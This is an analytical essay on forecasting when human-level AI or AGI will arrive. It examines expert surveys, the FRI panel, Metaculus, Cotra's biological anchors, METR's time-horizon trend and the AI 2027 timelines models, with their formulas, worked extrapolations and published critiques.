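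Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly. It also can't represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive, because it always approaches 100%. When respondents wrote "never", Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years.

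The published date comes from averaging these curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI is feasible by year t, the combined forecast for n people is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. For the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI, that year was 2047. This doesn't mean that half of them expected HLMI by 2047. Three people who gave it chances of 90%, 30% and 30% would also average 50%, although two of them thought it unlikely.

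The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the version of the question with fixed probabilities, and after 34 years in the version with fixed years. Earlier rounds showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and their date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Both surveys used both versions of the question, so the wording doesn't explain the change. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the meantime, and respondents may have learned from them. The same surveys asked about 32 narrower tasks. Respondents expected most of these within ten years anyway, which left less room for change, but the difference is still large: the dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

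### Why the gap between tasks and occupations matters

The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) can also do every occupation. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should therefore give full automation at least a 50% chance by the same year.

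Averaging cannot have caused this, because if every respondent had followed the rule, the averages would have followed it too. A difference between the groups who answered the two questions is also an unlikely cause, since Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random. The respondents apparently had no settled belief about when machines will outdo people at work, and the description they read strongly influenced the date they gave.

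One possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go, most often one in computing or mathematics. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Another possibility is that "occupation" brought physical work to mind more than "task" did. Also, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. If the order of the questions explains the difference, the HLMI answers, which supply the headline, could be the hasty ones. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* says that its own headline was biased because it left out the answers on full automation.

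The gap is as old as the series. In the first round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, 352 researchers already put full automation 122 years away. The fourth round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from December 2024. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives its dates:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap in years |
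|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round, while the date for full automation first moved 26 years later, then 66 years earlier over the next two rounds. AI Impacts published the newest figures in September 2026, when the answers were already about 21 months old. Only 10% of those invited replied. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences the survey draws its names from.

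### The expert panel and its conditional question

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026 the institute asked them how likely it was that a majority of the panel would recognise AGI before 2100 and, assuming that happened, in which year. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

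This format lets people express a doubt that the gamma curve hides, but readers have to combine the two answers. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, then its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is about 40%. That chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly, but it suggests a larger gap between the panel and the AI Impacts respondents than comparing 2050 with 2042 does.

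Part of the difference may come from what the forecasters were asked to predict. Unlike the panel's AGI, HLMI doesn't have to be on sale, but it has to cover physical work and cost less than human workers. The Institute's definition is also not entirely consistent. A footnote to its announcement describes the AGI milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th-percentile professional in the question itself.

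Asking forecasters to predict a panel's opinions can also cause confusion. Panel members had earlier estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress by 2030. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, a critic pointed out that these estimates may not be probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose a description isn't necessarily giving it a 30% chance of being right. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of a majority.

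Even if a majority of experts eventually say that AGI exists, that result may be hard to interpret. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to a Romanian report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews's definition was looser than the Institute's, requiring only that AI match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The poll was small and is weak evidence of what researchers in general believe, but it suggests that experts could vote on whether AGI has arrived and still disagree about what they had seen.

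### Metaculus

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, and the platform gives recent forecasts more weight when it combines them. Its two main AGI questions each define AGI by a list of tests that a single system must pass. For "weakly general" AI, the system must pass a conversation test in the style of the Loebner Prize (an annual Turing test contest), interpret a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, pass the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. For the stronger version, it must answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, assemble a model car and hold a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine.

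These criteria leave less to opinion, but a system that passes the tests may not be able to do most human work. For example, it could meet the stronger version and still be unable to replace a surgeon. The date also depends partly on whether someone runs every test on a single system.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on questions of this kind fell from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, even when the criteria include robotics. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of 23 August 2028 for the weaker version of AGI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900. The second date is slightly later than the five-year figure implies, so the fall may have stopped, or Sarma and colleagues may have rounded down. Metaculus users expect their version of AGI a decade or more before the surveyed researchers expect HLMI, but Metaculus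 sets an easier target, so its users aren't necessarily more optimistic about the same technology.

### When expert judgement is good

Research has found that expert performance depends more on the nature of the task than on anything about the expert. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce the psychologist James Shanteau's list of ten conditions. The table compares forecasts of rain with forecasts of AGI on seven of them.

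| Experts do well when | Tomorrow's rain | The date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| feedback is available | the gauge gives it the next day | none before AGI arrives |
| the task repeats | daily | a first arrival happens once |
| experts agree about what they are looking at | they share standard measurements | they dispute definitions and the meaning of test scores |
| objective analysis is possible | physical equations | trends, after a judgement about where they lead |
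| the problem breaks into parts | yes | partly |
| decision aids are common | computer models | a few models, all disputed |
| people expect some errors | yes | yes |

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues thought AGI timelines clearly met only the last condition. They considered feedback especially important, because expert performance drops sharply without it. A researcher who predicted in 2016 that HLMI would take 45 years will not know until 2061 whether the prediction was right.

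Their verdict now needs a small correction. Forecasters have begun to break the problem into parts, and shorter-range questions give them some feedback. On the Institute's panel, for instance, benchmark results outran most members' near-term expectations, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* records. Such results help people correct their views of the next year or two. They have been less useful for deciding whose AGI date to trust, since people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions about 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

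### Who counts as an expert on AGI

Surveys usually treat a recent publication in machine learning as the qualification. Publishing shows that someone knows how current systems work and probably which problems remain unsolved. But Grace and colleagues say that their respondents, though experts in AI research, have no unusual forecasting skill that the team knows of. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, and the combined forecast extended 24 years ahead. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that only 10.3% called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. She uses this figure, fairly, to show that campaigners for AI safety did not dominate the sample. It also means that most of the dates came from people without a particular interest in the subject, in a survey that took about 15 minutes. Muehlhauser, by comparison, thought he would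 have needed more than 40 hours to resist the optimism of the 1960s.

People who build the most advanced systems know things that outsiders don't, and their advantage may grow. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 of 25 researchers at leading companies and universities expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff may be right because they see more. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such a company, and its success would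 make many of them richer, so a survey cannot show how far each of these explains the gap.

The forecast date for AGI depends partly on which experts are surveyed. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that the conference someone attended made a statistically significant difference to every forecast. Those at HLAI, a conference on human-level AI, gave earlier dates and were less uncertain about them. Of the 170 respondents to an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 72 came from an AGI conference and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

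Even within one sample, forecasts vary with aspects of background that have little obvious connection to knowledge of AI. The 2023 respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Researchers with such degrees were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to take part, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that technical knowledge cannot settle disagreements about AGI and want a wider concept of expertise. They think people who expect AGI to transform society differ from sceptics mainly in their beliefs about history and technological change, including whether exponential trends continue and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. Engineers can infer little about a machine that nobody has built from knowing how today's systems work. Historians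 of technology could help test the assumption that progress will continue at its present rate. But they have never had feedback on a prediction of AGI either, and Fisher and Severini are more concerned with its effect on society than with when it becomes technically possible. Including a wider range of experts would reveal more assumptions, but none of them would have a proven record of predicting when AGI will arrive.

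Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for objective signs of reliability, such as a good record, a willingness to make clear and testable predictions, and a close connection with empirical work. They warn against choosing the expert who seems most convincing, because there is no evidence that people are good at picking between rival experts. These criteria can rule out some forecasters, but no forecaster yet has a good record on AGI itself, which is the most important criterion.

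### The case for asking experts anyway

Defenders of surveys can reply that individual forecasters don't need to be reliable. If their errors are independent, guesses that are too early and too late will partly cancel, and the average will be better than most of the guesses. The typical error of an average of n independent guesses is the typical error of one guess divided by the square root of n. The older database of predictions had a spread of 26 years. If all of that spread were independent error, averaging 1,714 answers would reduce the typical error to about eight months.

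Shared errors do not shrink in this way. The two versions of the HLMI question gave dates 17 years apart, although hundreds of people answered each one. Independent errors can't explain a difference that large, so the members of at least one group must have erred in the same direction. The gap between HLMI and full automation is also evidence of shared error. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how researchers would answer a particular question, which is why the margin of error around the combined forecast narrowed in 2023 even though the researchers' views had not moved closer together.

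Surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues give this some weight because they regard the methods as independent. But survey respondents and Metaculus users see the same new AI systems and can read each other's forecasts, so they could all overreact to the same news. The shared movement is good evidence that informed people have become more impressed by AI, but weaker evidence that the new dates are right.

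A better argument is that experts know things they can't easily put into a model. Someone who has spent years training AI systems may sense that a problem is close to being solved before any published trend shows it. Armstrong and colleagues, who otherwise criticise expert timelines, accept that such judgement may be the best tool available and that outsiders shouldn't confidently dismiss it. It is most believable for problems close to the researcher's own work. It helps less if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, and 52.4% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that a fundamental breakthrough was necessary. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with predicting when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Mathematicians understand the problem far better than anyone else, but that doesn't enable them to predict when it will be solved.

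Grace argues more modestly in the *FAQ* that governments that regulate AI, or decide not to, are already acting on guesses about its future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She recommends treating the survey results as rough estimates and investigating further before acting on exact numbers. It seems reasonable, then, for a government to take the surveys as a good reason to prepare for HLMI arriving within a few decades, but not to build a plan around 2042. Armstrong and colleagues note that when experts' direct judgements are poor, a simple model designed by the same experts often gives better results.

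## How do models turn computing power or task length into a date?

Someone who doubts a model's date can change one of its inputs and see how far the date moves, whereas someone who doubts a survey's date can do little except ask other people. Two families of models have been especially influential in AGI forecasting. Cotra's Biological Anchors (2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when a developer could afford it. More recent models extend METR's time-horizon trend, which tracks the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. Both families combine measurements with judgements, and the judgements can move the date by years.

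### The biological anchors

When Cotra built her model, nobody knew how to make a transformative AI, but the human brain showed that general intelligence takes only a finite amount of computation. Epoch AI's summary explains that her framework treats computation as a key bottleneck, which turns a question about future inventions into one about quantities of arithmetic. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered six hypotheses about how much computation training would take with the algorithms of 2020:

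- The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, thirty years comes to roughly 10²⁴ operations.
- The evolution anchor counts everything that our ancestors' nervous systems computed since the first neurons, roughly 10⁴¹ operations.
- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the human genome has bytes.
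- Three neural-network anchors assume a network of ordinary 2020 design that does about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in whether the network has to act for a short, medium or long time before it learns how well it did.

Cotra gave the neural-network anchors the most weight. For these she used the formula

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the network performs per second of its experience, and P is its number of parameters. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to get one useful piece of feedback. K and α describe how many such pieces of feedback a network of a given size needs.

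For F, Cotra multiplied her estimate of the brain's computation, 10¹⁵ operations a second, by ten because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. That factor is a judgement, and the estimate for P also rests largely on judgement, although it starts from measurements. Typical networks do between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. To estimate how often a transformative network would have to process an input, she looked at how often synapses fire (0.1 to 2 times a second), how fast people speak (about 2.5 words a second) and how quickly fighter pilots react (in about a tenth of a second). She settled on 0.1 to 10 times a second. Together these ranges give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters, and she centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

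The effective horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A network that answers customer-service calls might need only a short horizon, because most of its training would teach it to produce sensible English, which it can learn almost word by word. Cotra guessed that short-horizon networks could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work, or make it much more efficient. But a transformative AI might also need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting many years, and training might then have to run for a similarly long time to show whether a change had helped. The formula multiplies by the horizon, H, so a one-year horizon requires about thirty million times as much computation as a one-second horizon. Her medians for these anchors therefore ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations.

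She combined the six hypotheses by giving each a probability, though no experiment could have determined these weights. She gave 30% to the medium-horizon network, 20% to the short-horizon network, 15% to the long-horizon network, 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors, and 5% to the lifetime anchor. The remaining 10% allowed for the possibility that all six were too low.

### When the computation becomes affordable

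Cotra then estimated how the requirement would fall and how much computation developers could buy. Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less computation, and she assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every two to three years, more slowly than researchers had measured for image recognition. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of American GDP.

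For each year, the model compares the two sides:

P(affordable by year y) = P(computation required in year y ≤ computation affordable in year y)

The left side rises over time because algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and budgets grow. At Cotra's rates, it doubles in a little over nine months while budgets are growing. Going from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations takes about 23 doublings, which would take about 18 years, or 29 if budgets stopped growing. The choice of effective horizon can therefore move the date by decades.

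| Input | Cotra's main assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's computation | about 10¹⁵ operations a second | estimate from neuroscience |
| Allowance for cruder designs | ten times more | judgement |
| Parameters | about 3 × 10¹⁴ | measured ratios, then judgement |
| Data needed for a given size | a rising curve | measured on much smaller networks, then extended |
| Effective horizon | one second to several years | judgement |
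| Weights on the anchors | 5% to 30% each | judgement |
| Algorithmic progress | requirement halves every 2–3 years | measured on narrow tasks, then adjusted by judgement |
| Price of computation | halves every 2.5 years | measured trend, then extended |
| Largest training budget | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 years to a limit | judgement |

With her best-guess inputs, Cotra got a median of 2052. Rose Hadshar's analysis for the Forecasting Research Institute gives the corresponding probability by 2050 as about 46%. These figures refer to when the necessary computation becomes affordable. A developer would still have to decide to buy it and get the training to work.

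In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 after revising two inputs that she had set by judgment. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the transformation, a lower bar than she had previously had in mind. She also found it more plausible that developers could reach that bar with short-horizon training.

### Bounding or pinpointing

In December 2021, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI from the date when engineers can supply a computer with that much power. He noted that Moravec had used the brain's computing power in 1988 to predict human-level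 machines by about 2010. Cotra's version was far more detailed, but Yudkowsky thought it still relied on the same flawed comparison.

Karnofsky replied that the model is more useful for setting bounds on timelines than for pinpointing a date. He had made the same argument shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, in a summary on his blog Cold Takes. There he noted that developers will probably reach some of the model's most extreme milestones this century. If they can eventually spend as much computation on training as evolution used to produce humans, it becomes hard to argue that a lack of computation is the obstacle. This supports expecting transformative AI this century without relying on the exact weights.

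Karnofsky's reply supports a weaker claim than the one people usually quote. The bounds are extremely wide, since the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and a forecaster needs Cotra's judgements to get from them to a median of 2052. Readers understandably took that median seriously, because Karnofsky also called the method the best available way of making a best guess. The upper bound does not contradict Yudkowsky, who expected AGI sooner than the model predicted.

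The lower bound has been partly tested. Since about 2022, developers have trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic lifetime figure, but no change on the scale of the industrial revolution immediately followed. Cotra gave that anchor only 5%, so this result is not very surprising on her view. But it shows that matching the computation in a human childhood is not enough with current algorithms.

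### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's approach uses the time tasks take people, so it does not need an estimate of the brain's computing power. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, a small program of typed commands. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

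To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid skilled professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less sensitive to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks the researchers had to use their own estimates. They then ran each AI system about eight times on every task and counted each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at a level that represented human performance.

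An AI system usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues describe this decline with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task for a person, h is the AI system's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. If an AI system has a horizon of one hour and β is 1, using natural logarithms, the curve gives it an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. The real curves are similar, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

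The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, though people often read it as the time an AI system can work without supervision. AI systems usually finish the same tasks several times faster. One of the paper's main authors corrected the misreading in a note that METR (2026) published in January, and added that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

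The curve can also fit badly. *How to game the METR plot* cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, which succeeded on nearly 60% of its attempts at tasks lasting one to two hours but on none at those lasting two to four hours. These failures pulled the whole curve down and produced a horizon of 59 minutes. The critical part of the range contained only 14 samples.

### What a longer horizon means

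The human times used in this method depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors and the code's maintainers on some of METR's own programming tasks, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI systems performed as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An AI system with a ten-hour horizon based on contractors' times might therefore have a horizon of two hours or less on the same work based on maintainers' times.

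In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI systems as they get longer for people. They reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks by fitting a curve that could bend. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply it by ten and look the same on METR's chart.

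This weakens the idea that each doubling is an equal step, but the trend remains. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each AI system, and after rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR may therefore be measuring a real ability quite well even where the conversion into human hours is off. But a forecaster needs an accurate conversion, because a date for "one month of work" depends on the hours.

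ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which cannot be checked from the public data.

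### Drawing the trend line

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on such a chart represents exponential growth. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days on average.

METR has kept revising this figure. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons. The long-run doubling time was 196 days, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of the change came from the new suite, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, making the trend steeper. In March, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reported a statistical mistake. Correcting it lowered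 recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The 131- and 89-day figures predate this correction, so they are probably slightly too short.

A forecaster has to decide which of these measured rates to extend. The shortest period is the most relevant if developers have found a lasting way to improve their models faster. But it also contains the fewest models, so a few unusually good ones can change the slope. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend based only on 2024 and early 2025, because it rested on seven models.

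### A worked extrapolation

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. The number of doublings from there to a target horizon is

doublings = log₂(target horizon / 12 hours)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which takes 3.8 doublings. A year is about 2,000 hours and takes 7.4. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the dates:

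| Doubling time | Period it comes from | One month of work | One year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | April 2028 | April 2030 |

This calculation illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. The choice of trend alone moves the date for a year of work by almost two and a half years. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the 12-hour starting point would move the dates less, by about three and a half months at the fastest rate and eight months at the slowest. Requiring 80% success would add between seven and 16 months, assuming that the 80% horizon stays about five times shorter.

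Kwa and colleagues did a similar calculation in 2025 and expected a one-month horizon around the middle of 2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Even the slowest row of the table gives a date more than a year earlier, because AI systems have since improved faster than the old trend. The interval allowed for noise in the data, but Kwa and colleagues stressed that most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether the results would carry over to real work.

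They chose one month partly because new employees often take about that long to become useful. A system that can complete month-long tasks might therefore also be able to learn how a company works. They also cited Richard Ngo's concept of a "one-month AGI", a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month to do the same task. But they distinguished this from a one-month horizon on software tasks, which does not directly measure ability in law, management or physical work.

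*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does the same for a day, week, month and year of work. Following METR's rule, it leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours. It describes the resulting dates as extrapolations that hold only if the fitted trend continues.

#### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which an AI system fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The uncertainty was also large below 16 hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

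The table therefore starts close to the longest tasks METR could measure and extends far beyond them. A month of work is more than five times as long as the longest task in the suite, and a year is almost seventy times as long. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks would follow the same pattern as shorter ones. Difficulty could level off again, as it does for tasks of two to 30 minutes, or rise more steeply.

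METR has since tried to raise the limit. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The AI systems did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

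METR's original tasks were all scored automatically, but the extrapolation extends to a year of a researcher's work, which includes many decisions that no program can mark as right or wrong. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but improved on them at a similar rate. If that continued, messiness would make the predicted dates later without changing the rate of improvement.

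Ramez Naam disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares the extrapolations with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. The length of tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply, and the gap was widening. His comparison is closer to the work forecasters care about, but employees choose which tasks to give AI, so the figures may partly show what they trusted it with. Four or five months is also a short period for measuring a growth rate.

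### The AI 2027 model and its critics

The AI Futures Project used time horizons in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The model forecast when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder". One version extended METR's trend to the horizon such a coder would need. Another estimated when AI systems would master a set of research-engineering tasks, then added the estimated time needed to close the remaining gaps between those tasks and real work.

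In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, after going through both the write-up and the code. Much of the criticism concerned the "superexponential" version of the trend, to which the forecasters gave a little under half of the weight. In this version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

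T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether the AI system starts with a horizon of one hour or one second. Titotal objected that a forecast supposedly built on measured horizons should depend much more on their lengths. The curve also fitted the historical data poorly, and a graph of it that the forecasters had shown the public did not match the curve in their code.

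Lifland replied that titotal had found real mistakes, and the forecasters corrected the graph and revised the model. But he defended the superexponential idea. He argued that moving from one-day to two-day tasks may require new skills, while someone who can manage a one-year project needs few additional skills to manage a two-year one. Kwa and colleagues accept part of this reasoning, saying that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon.

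Lifland's argument makes it plausible that growth will eventually become faster than exponential. It doesn't establish when this will begin or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, and the predicted date depends on both. METR found that a plain exponential fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. The later speed-up is some evidence for faster-than-exponential growth, but a switch from one exponential trend to a faster one would look similar over a few years.

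Titotal and the forecasters' larger disagreement was about what such a model is for. Titotal thought the simulations made guesses look more scientific than they were. The forecasters saw modelling as a way to make their guesses explicit, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that their forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement because the evidence was too thin to extrapolate conclusively. The disclaimer is accurate, but it came eight months after publication, when many readers had already taken the model to be more rigorous than that. The forecasters later graded their predictions and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*).

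### From time horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project's new model, released at the end of 2025, links time horizons to "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If an improved algorithm needs half as many operations for the same result, the same hardware provides twice the effective compute. The forecaster first chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need. The model extrapolates the relationship between effective compute and time horizons to find how much effective compute would produce that horizon, then estimates when a leading company will have that much. It also accounts for AI systems speeding up the research that improves the next ones.

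Like Cotra's model, this one turns an ability into an amount of computation and the computation into a date, but it uses the performance of existing AI systems where Cotra used the brain. The horizon required for an automated coder, like her effective horizon, is a guess that has a large effect on the date.

In April 2026, revised inputs moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to METR's enlarged task suite and added newly tested models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

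On a simple exponential trend, reducing the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon, it would need 9.7 doublings to reach one year of work. These would take about 53 months at the old rate and 39 at the new one. Even the new rate would reach one year of work only in spring 2029, almost a year after Kokotajlo's median, so his forecast also relied on faster-than-exponential progress. He based the lower requirement on his impression of one model, while the new doubling time came from data that the forecasters had to choose how to read.

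### Uplift, revenue and the November revision

By August, Lifland and colleagues wanted an alternative to time horizons. They acknowledged that people disagree strongly about how far the horizon trend will bend upwards as effective compute grows, and that this can produce very different predictions. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder would need. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' software engineers.

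An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today and that the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months. After a year and a half, the excess would be 4 and engineers would be five times as fast as they would be without AI. Uplift is closer than a score on test tasks to what an automated coder would do. But companies seldom measure it well, and someone still has to decide what level of uplift corresponds to an automated coder. Adding the new methods made the forecasts only slightly earlier, though the forecasters felt somewhat more confident in them.

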